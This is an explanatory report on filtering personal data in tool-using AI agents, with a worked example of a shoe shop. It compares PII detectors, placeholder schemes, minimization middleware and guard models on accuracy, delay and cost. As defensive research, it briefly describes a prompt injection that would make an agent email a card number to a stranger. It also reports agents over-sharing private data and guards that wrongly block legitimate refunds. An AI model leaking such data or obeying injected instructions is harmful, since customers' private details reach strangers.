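Patterns alone caught 800 of the 900 personal items (88.9%). The 100 they missed were the references' names, one per resume. The three designs with a name recognizer caught all 900. Even the slowest of the three took less than 0.05 seconds per resume, so speed is no reason to leave the recognizer out. In the shop's reply, patterns and the order record would catch Dana's details but miss Rose Palmer's name.

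The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the 100 reference names came from a list of only five and every resume had the same layout. Even if those five were a random sample of names, catching all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 45%. Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some items in real text.

Their definition of a leak is also lenient. They count an item as leaked only if the complete value remains in the text. If a filter masked "Rose" in "Rose Palmer" but left "Palmer", they would count the name as caught.

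### When a pallet jack becomes a person

A filter can also remove too much. The name recognizer in the resume test took "jack" in "pallet jack", a hand truck for moving goods, for a person's name. Masking it would have removed a skill that matters for a warehouse job. Yashwant and colleagues call this over-redaction and score it alongside leaks. If L of P personal items leak, and K of B business terms survive, the two measures are:

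recall = 1 − L / P

retention = K / B

A filter that masked every word would have perfect recall and zero retention.

All four designs left all 600 business terms unredacted, but those with a recognizer did so only because the researchers had added a stop-list. The list makes the filter ignore any detected name that contains certain words, including "jack". This reduces over-redaction, but it could also leak the name of a reference called Jack Palmer.

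A boot shop could have similar trouble with Dr. Martens, a brand that looks like a person's name. If a filter masked the brand in a tool result, the agent might be unable to identify the boots the customer was returning. It might then refund the wrong pair, which could do as much harm as leaking a name.

Over-redaction is easy to overlook because the output still looks tidy. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter shows an email before and after masking. Along with the names and contact details, the filter removed a product's launch date and a project's file number, neither of which seems to identify a person. A filter that also removed the shop's order numbers would make many replies useless.

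### Fifty-one types of data in 25 languages

Resumes in a single layout show little about how a filter handles varied text. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a much broader test, with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages and nine scripts. The synthetic texts include emails, chat transcripts, support tickets and logs, and some mix languages or contain partly hidden data.

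The researchers ran five detectors on 1,000 of these texts. Their main measure counts a detection as correct if it has the right type and overlaps any part of the labeled item. A stricter version requires the detection to start and end exactly where the labeled item does. The last column shows recall on the most sensitive types, such as religion, health, criminal offenses and date of birth.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | Recall, most sensitive types |
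|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 77% |

Presidio did worst on the most sensitive items, which could do the most harm. It found only 7% of them, compared with 23% of the least sensitive, such as cities and job titles. Details such as a religion or an illness are hard for it to detect because they have no fixed format and are not names. The other four detectors did better on the most sensitive items than on the rest.

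Vats and colleagues attribute much of Privacy Filter's 57% to its broad labels for account and identity numbers, and found that it still had difficulty with types such as religion. Its average F1 score across all 51 types, which counts rare types as much as common ones, is 0.254, compared with 0.619 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The gap between filter designs was wider for partly hidden data, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. Presidio found 23% of items written in full but only 2% of partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

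Some of the low scores come from how REDACT labels its data. It labels a full name three times, as a whole name, a given name and a surname. If a filter marks "Rose Palmer" once, it protects her but may miss two of the labels. REDACT also labels masks such as "[NAME]", which a filter doesn't need to remove.

The test may also favor language models. Vats and colleagues point out that generated texts tend to state religion or health in distinctive words, which makes these details easier to spot. People also disagreed about how sensitive some items were, so the 7% and 77% are better treated as evidence of a large gap than as exact rates.

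### Scoring real documents

A phone number needs less protection in a public directory than in a medical record. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such differences. It has 200 hand-labeled documents, about half based on real ones such as tax forms and hospital notes. *Mandatory* items, such as passwords, need masking in any context, while the need to mask *contextual* items depends on who will see them and why.

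Their measure, called the R-Score, is

R = mandatory items covered / (mandatory items + contextual penalties + false-alarm penalties).

A half-masked mandatory item adds half a point to the numerator. Masking only part of a contextual item incurs a penalty, but masking all of it or none of it does not. Masking harmless text usually adds 1 to the denominator, or 2 if the filter masks a whole stretch between two items.

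Suppose the card, the email address, Rose Palmer's name and her street address are mandatory in the shop's reply, and the knee operation is contextual. A filter that masks everything mandatory except the street address scores 3/4, or 0.75. If it also masks the word "boots", its score falls to 3/5, or 0.60, the same as if it had missed a fifth mandatory item. Masking all of "knee operation" as well doesn't change the score, but masking half of it lowers the score further, to 3/5.5, or about 0.55.

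The table gives average R-Scores for some of the 35 models tested. The GLiNER model shown is the best of its family.

| Model | All documents | Emails | Code | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
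| GLiNER | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Privacy Filter nearly matches Qwen3.5, a general model with hundreds of times as many parameters, and beats every larger model on code. It does much worse on logs, which resemble some of the raw records that an agent's tools return. The email, code and log categories contain only 16 or 17 documents each, so small differences between models in these categories mean little. The researchers had the large general models mask the text with file-editing tools, which worked better than a free-form request.

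Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact parts of the documents. On average, they masked 89% of mandatory items and left 94% of harmless stretches of text unmasked, but masked only 48% of contextual items. Some people masked nearly every contextual item and others almost none. On the 48 documents used for comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, the most common human choices 0.77 and Privacy Filter 0.64. No filter can satisfy everyone on contextual items, so a company has to decide which ones its filter should mask.

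### Why does one filter score both 96% and 51%?

OpenAI's headline result for Privacy Filter is an F1 of 96% on a public dataset called PII-Masking-300k. The same model scored barely half that on REDACT. The table shows these results beside others for the same model:

| Test | What counts as a match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, tested by OpenAI | Each token | 0.960 |
| PII-Masking-300k, tested by OpenAI | Exact span | 0.926 |
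| PII-Masking-300k, tested by Uppala | Exact span | 0.855 |
| English customer support | Exact span | 0.596 |
| REDACT | Any overlap, right type | 0.512 |
| Medical questions | Exact span | 0.464 |
| REDACT | Exact span | 0.171 |

OpenAI matched the dataset's labels to Privacy Filter's eight categories and dropped those with no counterpart. Vats and colleagues kept all 51 of REDACT's types, including some that Privacy Filter has no label for. A filter that ignores health information therefore loses points only on the second test.

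*Languages.* PII-Masking-300k covers six western European languages, while REDACT covers 25 languages. De Bourcy and colleagues found F1 scores of 0.93 for Portuguese, 0.88 for Arabic and 0.76 for Hausa on synthetic text. Uppala reports that the filter fails almost completely on Ukrainian and Farsi, with scores of about 0.03 and 0.04, and advises against using it for non-Latin scripts.

Uppala's result probably reflects the type of text more than the writing system. The test used names from news and encyclopedia-style text, and Privacy Filter's training favors private individuals over public figures. The filter scored 0.40 even on the English part, and de Bourcy and colleagues measured 0.90 for Russian, which uses almost the same alphabet as Ukrainian.

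A filter's score depends on the rule for matching its output to the labels. Suppose the labelled address is "18 Mill Lane" and the filter marks only "Mill Lane". A token-based score counts two of the three tokens as found. An exact-span score counts one missed address and one false alarm. A score based on any overlap counts the address as found, although the house number is still visible. Privacy Filter's score on REDACT falls from 0.512 to 0.171 under stricter matching, which shows that it often finds roughly the right place but marks a different start or end from the label.

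The R-Score is also stricter than F1 because it gives a lower number for the same errors. If every item is either fully masked or fully missed and no contextual penalties apply, an R-Score of R corresponds to an F1 of 2R / (1 + R). An R-Score of 0.58 would then equal an F1 of about 0.73, so Privacy Filter's results on the two kinds of test are closer than they appear.

A filter scores better on text that resembles its training data and is labeled by the same rules. In the SPY dataset of medical and legal questions, only information about the person asking counts as personal, so masking a doctor's name counts as a false alarm. De Bourcy and colleagues measured a token F1 of 0.545 on SPY with the released model. Further training on 1% of the dataset's training examples raised this to 0.879, and 10% raised it to 0.962. Much of that gain probably came from learning SPY's rules, since the original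 model already found 80% of the labeled tokens.

Correcting the test labels can change a filter's score. OpenAI had a language model review items that Privacy Filter had flagged but that were not labeled as personal data in the dataset. Excluding about 10,000 that appeared to be personal data raised F1 from 96.0% to 97.4%. OpenAI made no similar corrections for labeled items that the filter had missed, because people agreed with the reviewing model on only 85% of those.

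### Measuring a filter on a team's own text

The ranking of detectors also changes with the type of text. On Uppala's English customer-support examples, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.60, ahead of Presidio (0.43), GPT-4o (0.42) and GLiNER (0.35). On medical questions, GPT-4o led with 0.70, while GLiNER had 0.50 and Privacy Filter 0.46. A company that relied on one published ranking could easily choose the wrong filter. NVIDIA (2026), which offers a detector based on GLiNER, also warns that the detector's performance varies by domain, format and threshold.

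A single score can hide the errors that matter most to a shop. In the customer-support test, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but 0.39 for names and 0.30 for addresses. It found 84% of all labeled items, but only 46% of its flags exactly matched a label. Some of the other flags had the wrong boundaries, and some marked text that was not labeled as personal in the dataset.

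The shop should therefore test filters on a few hundred of its own replies and tool results. Staff would first agree on rules for contextual items, such as whether a city needs masking when it appears without a street. They would then mark every item that must go and every term that must stay, including order numbers and brand names. For each filter, the shop could count:

- leaks of each type of data, with a separate count for items that are only partly masked
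- necessary terms that the filter removed
- both kinds of error in each language and format, such as emails and raw order records

The test needs many different names, because repeating five names 60 times does not give 300 independent items. If a filter misses none of n independent items, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching all 300 of 300 different names would therefore suggest a miss rate below about 1%.

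The shop can also use the labeled examples to train a better filter, as long as it keeps some aside for testing. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, and it outperformed the untuned Privacy Filter after about 500 examples of synthetic English text. On French, German and Spanish customer-support text, 100 examples were enough. Uppala seems to have accepted overlapping matches from XLM-RoBERTa but required exact ones from Privacy Filter, so XLM-RoBERTa might need more examples to outperform it if both were scored the same way. Uppala didn't test Privacy Filter with the same extra training. The SPY results suggest that training could help it just as much.

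## What should a filter do with personal data that a tool needs?

The shop's agent needs Dana's email address to send a receipt, and it reads the address in the order record from `get_order`. If a filter masks the address in that record, `send_email` won't have an address to use. If the filter masks nothing, the agent can copy the address into any later tool call, note or log.

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) traced items of personal data through a simple scripted agent with no protection. About 49% of the items reached its search queries, 75% reached its tool calls, and all reached its memory.

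### Six treatments

A filter that finds `dana.holt@example.com` in the order record can treat it in several ways, each with a different effect on the next tool call.

| Treatment | What the agent reads | What happens to `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No order record at all | The agent can't continue with the order |
| Mask | `[EMAIL]` | The call fails for lack of an address |
| Hash | A fixed code computed from the address | The call fails, but the agent can tell whether two records share an address |
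| Numbered placeholder | `[EMAIL_1]` | The call works if code restores the address first |
| Realistic substitute | `ashley.wise@example.net` | The call works if code restores the address, and otherwise goes to the wrong place |
| Generalize | "an email address" | The call fails |

Masking can also hide a difference that the refund rule depends on. If the original card and the new one both appear as `[CARD]`, neither the agent nor a verifier can tell them apart. Numbered placeholders keep the distinction by labelling the card that paid for the boots `[CARD_1]` and the new one `[CARD_2]`. Hashes keep it too, but unless the hash uses a secret key, anyone can test a guessed phone number by hashing it and comparing the results.

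Generalizing suits tools that need less detail than the agent has. A courier's price calculator, for example, may need only a postcode. But a language model may not generalize enough. When a small model did the rewriting in a test by Ma and colleagues, 12.9% of exact identifiers still reached the agent's final action, compared with 13.7% with no protection and about 3% with placeholders.

Sometimes the shop can avoid the problem by changing the tool. If `send_email` took a customer number and looked up the email address itself, the agent would not need to read the address.

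### Restoring the address at the right tool

With reversible replacement, the agent works with placeholders while other code keeps the real values. For Dana's receipt, it would work like this:

1. The filter finds the address in the result of `get_order`, replaces it with `[EMAIL_1]`, and saves the pair in a private table that the model can't read.
2. The agent proposes a `send_email` call with `[EMAIL_1]` as the recipient.
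3. The middleware checks that `send_email` may receive an email address in that field, then puts the real address into the call just before the tool runs.
4. If the tool's result repeats the address, the filter replaces it with `[EMAIL_1]` again before the agent reads it.

If the agent put `[EMAIL_1]` into a web search instead, the search service would receive only the placeholder.

Ma and colleagues measured how much the timing of step 3 matters, using 200 agent tasks. When code restored values while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text released to the agent. When the code waited for the authorized tool, 1.6% were. That gap follows almost directly from the design, but the agent's behavior changed too. The actions it wrote before the final restoration contained 4.8% of identifiers with early restoration and 2.7% with late restoration. Its helpfulness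 scores were similar (2.15 and 2.26 out of 3).

Checking that the agent may use a tool doesn't protect personal data if an attacker can choose the recipient. An attacker could inject an instruction to email `[CARD_1]` to a stranger, and middleware that doesn't check where the placeholder appears would fill in the card number. To prevent this, the shop could restore card numbers only in `issue_refund`, and email addresses only in the recipient field of `send_email`.

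Attackers can also target the private table. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, an attacker who stole one session's credential recovered every value from that session but none from others, while the master key exposed all sessions. An agent with shell access might be able to read the table if both were on the same machine, so the shop should store the table elsewhere.

### Do placeholders survive the model?

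Code can restore the original value only if the model has copied its placeholder in a recognizable form. In October 2026, Beskorovainyi's *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* tested this on synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries in UK English and Russian. The program pii-roundtrip replaced the personal data with placeholders such as `[PERSON_1]`. Two local models, with 9 and 12 billion parameters, then wrote a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 documents per language, and the program restored the original values.

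Only one placeholder failed across the 760 English answers, and the program recognized all 65 others that the models had altered. In Russian, the program correctly restored only 94.6% of name placeholders with the worse-performing model, below the 99% target. Russian names change their endings with grammatical case, and the program often chose the wrong form, such as the plural "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov". About a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one wrong name.

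Models also write placeholders that the program never issued. The smaller model wrote 21 of these in the English answers and 85 in the Russian ones, often `[ORG_2]` for an organization the document didn't name. The private table has no entry for them, so they stay visible in the finished letter. In the shop, the middleware should stop a call that contains an unknown `[EMAIL_2]` and send the agent a list of the existing placeholders.

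Beskorovainyi's earlier tests of another tool, pii-guard, show how much the prompt and the restoring code matter. With pii-guard's own prompt, the smaller model left out every placeholder in 25 of 40 answers. With a more general prompt, the larger model omitted a closing slash from 29 placeholders in a single answer. The tool's strict parser couldn't restore any of the 29, but a more tolerant parser restored them all.

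Confusing two people can be worse than losing a name. An early version of pii-roundtrip gave the same placeholder to a landlord and a tenant who shared a surname, so a restored letter could name the wrong person. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice. The restoration score would also miss the error, since it measures only whether a value appears somewhere in the answer.

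The English result is encouraging, but Beskorovainyi built the program and developed it on documents from the same generator. The models wrote letters and summaries, not tool calls, so the shop would need to test how reliably its agent copies a placeholder into an argument.

### Placeholders or realistic substitutes?

Some systems replace personal data with invented values of the same type, so "Sarah Mitchell" might become "Ashley Wise". *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) argues that such substitutes preserve the meaning of a request better than labels do. On 1,123 synthetic requests, the versions with substitutes had an average BERTScore similarity of 94.85% to the originals, compared with 81.59% for versions redacted by Presidio. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts.

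This comparison is weak evidence of which treatment produces better answers. It scores the altered request, not the model's reply, and a sentence with an ordinary name in it will resemble the original more than one with a label. The two systems also used different detectors, and Presidio's labels were not numbered.

Jathanna also asked a model to recover the original values. The model recovered none of 196 from requests with substitutes and 3 of 196 from requests with labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

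Ma and colleagues measured how helpful an agent was under each method, and their results favor placeholders over realistic substitutes. Helpfulness averaged 2.42 out of 3 with no protection, 2.21 with placeholders from their best detector, and 1.69 with realistic substitutes. They attribute the lower score for substitutes to the agent acting on the invented values. For a team whose agent calls tools, this evidence is more relevant than a similarity score.

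Placeholders also fail more safely than invented values. If the middleware doesn't restore `[EMAIL_1]`, the email tool will probably reject it, whereas an invented address could belong to a stranger, who would then receive Dana's receipt.

Restoring the real values is harder too, because a model may shorten "Ashley Wise" to "Ashley". Code that searches for the first name alone could replace "Ashley" with Sarah's name in an unrelated mention of "Ashley County". Jathanna reduces this risk by searching for parts of a name only when the full name is missing from the reply. SurrogateShield also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with substitutes for the model, so that the restored values don't return to the model with the next message.

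Dates need special care because an agent often has to compare them. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and Dana ordered the boots 17 days ago. If a filter replaced each date independently, the gap could become several years and the agent might refuse a valid return. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes shifting every date in a document by the same number of days, which nearly always preserves order and duration. The filter has to shift today's date as well, or the agent will still miscalculate how long ago Dana ordered.

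The system encrypts phone and card numbers while keeping their length and punctuation, so a secret key can restore them without a lookup table. Exact restoration succeeded 99.9% of the time, but the system protects only the data its detector finds.

### Who receives the data, and why?

Reversible replacement needs a rule for which tools may receive which values. One basis for such a rule is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits its setting, including whom the information is about, who receives it and on what terms. An email address may therefore be safe to share in some settings but not in others.

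The shop's rules might look like this:

| Data | Refund service | Email to Dana | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the gift card on the account | Yes | Last four digits | No |
| Dana's email address | No | As the recipient only | No |
| Rose Palmer's name and address | No | Only if Dana supplied them | Yes |
| Dana's knee operation | No | No | No |

A PII filter can't apply these rules by itself, because it labels Rose Palmer's address the same way whether the agent is booking the courier or writing a note on the refund. The middleware also needs the tool, the field and the purpose of the call as input.

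*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tables to test agents on business tasks. In its healthcare example, the registration and prescription tools may receive a patient's symptom, but the payment and notification tools may not. On the tasks written for the benchmark, nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. Yet they made about 51% of the possible forbidden disclosures in support tickets and 35% in messages handing work to another team, even though the requests were harmless and there was no attacker. Much of the data leaked through free-text fields such as notes and summaries. The body of an email is also a free-text field.

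### ToolMinimize

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (August 2026) presented a middleware system that rewrites a tool call so that it carries only the data the tool needs. They first measured how often agents send more than the tool needs. They gave three models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office or asking a manager for a day off. Each model answered the requests once with a standard prompt and once with instructions and examples on minimizing private data.

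By default, between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary private data. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks. The privacy instructions helped two of the models much more than the third. The last column of the table comes from a later test of ToolMinimize.

| Model | Calls that over-shared, standard prompt | Calls that over-shared, privacy prompt | Privacy cost removed by ToolMinimize |
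|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% | 81.2% |

ToolMinimize works in four stages. In Li and Xu's example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and the agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address.

1. *Classify.* Patterns and a list of sensitive places pick out the private items. The hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4 because it suggests an illness, and the street address and ZIP code have a sensitivity of 3 each.
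2. *Score.* The system calculates the privacy cost of the call.
3. *Analyze.* It checks the tool's description to see what the tool needs. Here, a note from the developer says that a city is enough.
4. *Rewrite.* It replaces the location with "New York, NY". In other calls it might delete an optional field, insert a harmless substitute, or shorten a value such as a ZIP code.

The privacy cost of a call is a sum over the private items in it:

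cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity).

Exposure ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. The necessity factor is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it does not. The weather service is an outside company and needs none of the three items, so the original call has a penalty of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. After the rewrite, only the city remains, which the service does need, so the penalty is 0. If the tool ran on the user's device, the original call would have a penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

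In the later test, the same three models made 307 live calls across 90 scenarios, and ToolMinimize cut the average privacy cost by 81% to 92%. The reduction was 79% on the tool descriptions of 25 public MCP servers, none of which had a developer's note about what data was necessary.

These percentages count only data that the classifier detects. It found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and 73.9% with a name recognizer added. Data it misses goes to the tool unchanged and isn't counted in the score before or after the rewrite. The true reduction is therefore smaller, perhaps much smaller for calls with many names and phone numbers.

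The basic version also treats the whole body of an email as necessary, so the mention of Dana's knee operation would stay in the message. An optional check uses a language model to decide whether the task needs each detected item. This check raised the reduction on live calls to 85–96%, but it delays each call.

Rewriting can also remove too much. Li and Xu report that every rewritten live call remained valid, but they checked only that the arguments had the right format and included the fields marked as required. When they ran 20 scenarios against simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests, where ToolMinimize had removed an address that the tool needed. The shop could have the same problem with a courier booking unless the tool's description said that a street address was required.

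### Do newer models share less?

The three models in that study date from 2024. In November 2026, *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested four newer ones: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. It used 120 travel, shopping and healthcare tasks, in which each value is labelled as one to send, ask the user about, or withhold.

With no protection, the models still sent 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about in standard tasks, and 76% in tasks with stricter privacy limits. A privacy instruction reduced both figures to about 4%, but task success fell from 97% to 75% in the standard tasks and to 69% in the stricter ones. The newer models seem to follow such instructions more closely than the 2024 models did and, as a result, to leave out data that the tools need. However, the two studies count different things, and neither tested the newest models from OpenAI,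 Anthropic or Google.

Fu and Fu's system, ArguShield, decides separately about each value in a call. It checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool is a suitable recipient. Fixed rules then send the value, hold it until the user confirms, or remove it. Unauthorized releases fell to 9% in standard tasks and 6% in the stricter ones, while task success stayed at 97%. Removing the recipient check increased unauthorized releases more than removing either of the other two, which supports the view that a filter shouldn't decide by the type of data alone.

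ArguShield also cut unauthorized releases from 84% to 3% with tool descriptions from 26 public MCP servers. However, its relevance check uses each task's success criteria, which a shop may not have written down for every request. Most of the remaining errors were overly cautious. Values withheld unnecessarily made up 43% of them, needless questions to the user 39%, and improper releases 18%.

The 97% success rate applies when users approve every value they are asked about, and they were asked about roughly a fifth of all values. With simulated users who refused every time, success was still 93%. Real customers may misunderstand the questions or tire of them. Dana's email address would probably prompt a question, because it comes from the order record and not from Dana's message. The shop could avoid asking every customer by deciding in advance that `send_email` may always use the address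 on the order as the recipient.

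## How much time and money does each design cost?

A personal-data filter can check a message in a few hundredths of a second, while a verifier may take ten seconds or more to approve a refund. The total delay also depends on whether a design checks every tool call or only a few, and on how many calls it blocks, because a blocked call makes the conversation longer.

### A formula for the delay

The time that a guardrail adds to a task is

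added time = n·t + r·u − p

where n is the number of checks, t is the time per check, r is the number of extra turns that follow blocks, u is the time per turn, and p is the time during which checks overlap with other work.

Suppose the shop's verifier takes 8 seconds per check and blocks a refund because the customer hasn't confirmed the amount. The agent asks for confirmation, the customer says yes, and the agent proposes the refund again. The two checks take 16 seconds. If the question and the answer take 3 seconds each, the total is 22 seconds. A real customer might take a minute to answer, and then the question and answer would take longer than the checks.

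Checks are easiest to overlap with the agent's work when the agent is writing a reply. A guard model can check one sentence while the agent writes the next, so only the check on the last sentence adds to the wait. The shop must not send a refund until the checks on it have finished, but it can run them at the same time and wait only for the slowest. If a PII filter takes 0.04 seconds and the verifier takes 8, running them together takes 8 seconds. The agent could also do a read-only lookup while it waits.

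### Measured delays

Two more systems fall between a PII filter and a large verifier. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) presents AgentRedGuard, a 142-million-parameter classifier that checks tool results for injected instructions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter guard model that decides whether to run a tool call, ask a person or refuse.

The table gives the time for one check. The figures for patterns, name recognition, AgentRedGuard and PolicyGuard are medians.

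| Check | Time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.2 ms | Workstation CPU, resumes averaging 523 characters |
| ToolMinimize | 1.8 ms | One tool call |
| Name recognizer plus patterns | 13 ms | Workstation CPU, same resumes |
| Presidio | 38 ms | Workstation CPU, same resumes |
| AgentRedGuard | 39 ms | One core of an Apple M-series CPU, one tool result |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.15 s | One NVIDIA A40 GPU, one agent step, 3 tokens written |
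| StepGuard 4B | 0.60 s | AgentDojo tool calls, 196 tokens written |
| TS-Guard 7B | 0.92 s | Same setup as StepGuard, 222 tokens written |
| Safety Sentry 4B | 1.57 s | One NVIDIA A40 GPU, one agent step, 78 tokens written |
| PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4-mini | 2.6 s | Hosted model, policy and whole conversation |
| PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 | 7.9 s | Same |
| PolicyGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 s | Same |
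| PolicyGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.2 s | Same |

The rows come from different tests, so small gaps between them mean little. StepGuard is the same size as Safety Sentry and generates two and a half times as many tokens, but finishes in less than half the time. This is probably due more to different hardware or serving software than to the design of either guard. Reported times for Llama Guard also vary. Dingeto and Leeney put the 8-billion-parameter version at 25 to 50 ms on an A10G GPU, a third or less of the time that Chen and colleagues measured.

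Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Chen and colleagues ran Llama Guard and Safety Sentry on the same type of GPU, and Llama Guard was ten times as fast despite being the larger model. Llama Guard writes little more than "safe" or "unsafe", while Safety Sentry reasons briefly, gives its decision, and then writes an explanation and sometimes a question for the user. A team that wants a faster check should therefore look at how much a guard writes before looking for a smaller one. With Safety Sentry, an application could also run a call as soon as it is approved, without waiting for the rest of the text.

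AgentRedGuard's 39 ms delay is too short for users to notice, and 95% of scans finish within about 72 ms. Dingeto and Leeney argue instead that users don't notice the delay because it falls between the tool's result and the model's next step. But users still wait during that time, because the agent can't safely read the result until the scan ends.

PII filters can take longer to load than to run. Yashwant and colleagues measured 5.0 seconds to load Presidio and 1.7 seconds to load the name recognizer alone, compared with less than a millisecond for patterns. A server that runs all day loads the filter once, but a cloud function that starts afresh for an occasional request could have to reload it every few messages. The true gap between Presidio and the recognizer may be smaller, because the researchers loaded Presidio first in the same process. A second design that also used Presidio then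 loaded in 1.4 seconds.

### From one check to a whole task

Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard to check every tool call on AgentDojo. Each check took 0.6 seconds and the average task had 4.22 calls, so the checks added 2.5 seconds per task, or about 7% of the total time.

Safety Sentry also checks every step. Its timing test covered 277 steps in 50 cases, about 5.5 per case, and at that rate the checks would add almost 9 seconds to each case. The agent itself, running on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step, so the guard made each step about 42% longer.

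PolicyGuard's checks are much slower, but it makes fewer of them because it skips read-only calls. For each agent, Kang and colleagues timed all 200 runs of their airline test (50 tasks, run four times each). The fourth column below is the number of checks multiplied by the median time per check, and the last is the difference between the average task times with and without PolicyGuard.

| Agent and verifier | Checks per task | Median check | Estimated time for checks | Measured added time |
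|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 for both | 1.27 | 7.9 s | 10.0 s | 13.0 s |
| GPT 5.4 with GPT 5.4-mini as verifier | 1.08 | 2.6 s | 2.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both | 1.30 | 11.3 s | 14.7 s | 19.1 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro for both | 1.58 | 19.2 s | 30.3 s | 44.8 s |

With GPT 5.4, the checks account for roughly 10 of the 13 added seconds. Extra turns after blocks probably account for much of the rest. In tasks that required changing a booking, PolicyGuard added an average of 3.8 agent or customer turns to the usual 19.3.

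This split is only approximate. The median covers checks that passed and includes the time the tool took to run. A check that blocks a call also has to write a message to the agent, so it may take longer. The speed of the hosted models and the length of the conversations also vary from run to run, which can easily hide a difference of a few seconds. In the GPT 5.4-mini row, for example, the checks should have added nearly 3 seconds, but the tasks took only 0.4 seconds longer than those with no verifier.

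The delay also varies between customers, which the averages don't show. A customer who only asks about a baggage rule triggers no checks, while one who changes a booking may wait for several.

ToolGuard's compiled rules also slow conversations. They added 5.8 turns to the GPT 5.4 agent's booking changes, while PolicyGuard added 3.8. With Sonnet, ToolGuard added 3.9 turns and PolicyGuard added 1.7. The retries that follow ToolGuard's fixed error messages probably explain the difference. Kang and colleagues estimate that ToolGuard's code made 7 to 10 database lookups of its own in each of these runs. Lookups are fast in a simulation but might not be in a real airline's booking system.

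### What a verifier adds to the bill

The 200 runs with GPT 5.4 cost $10.83 without a guard and $13.08 with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard raised the cost per run by 21%, from 5.4 to 6.5 cents.

The next table shows the same calculation for the other agents and for ToolGuard. The last column shows the cost per completed task, which is each cost divided by the share of runs that succeeded.

| Agent | Guard | Cost per run | Cost per successful run |
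|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 5.4¢ | 8.5¢ |
| | ToolGuard | 5.8¢ | 10.1¢ |
| | PolicyGuard | 6.5¢ | 9.2¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23.5¢ | 28.9¢ |
| | ToolGuard | 29.4¢ | 50.2¢ |
| | PolicyGuard | 25.1¢ | 29.7¢ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 9.2¢ | 13.2¢ |
| | ToolGuard | 10.7¢ | 21.0¢ |
| | PolicyGuard | 9.9¢ | 14.3¢ |

With Sonnet and Gemini, runs cost more under ToolGuard than under PolicyGuard, even though ToolGuard's checks call no model. This is probably because the agent retries, and each retry sends the growing conversation through the model again. ToolGuard compares even worse on cost per successful run because it blocked so many legitimate changes.

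If the verifier cost the shop about as much as it did in the airline test, 1.1 cents per conversation, preventing one wrongful $80 refund in about 7,100 conversations would cover its model calls. That calculation leaves out the 13-second delay and the customers who give up after a false alarm, either of which could easily cost the shop more than the model calls.

A smaller verifier avoids most of the added cost and time. Replacing GPT 5.4 with GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier cut the total cost by about 13%, leaving an added cost of roughly 0.3 cents per run, and the median check time fell from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds. But it also halved PolicyGuard's gain in tasks solved every time. The agent reliably refused 22 of the 24 forbidden requests instead of all 24, and completed 4 of the 26 legitimate changes instead of 5.

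The small verifier needs the checklist, though. When the verifier had only the policy text, the agent solved 44% of the tasks every time, slightly less than with no verifier. Generating the checklist adds little cost, because the verifier reuses it in every later conversation.

Prefix caching may reduce the remaining expense. With it, a model provider reuses its earlier processing when two prompts begin with the same text. The timing tests did not use prefix caching, but it would suit a verifier whose prompt begins with the policy, because the policy is the same for every customer.
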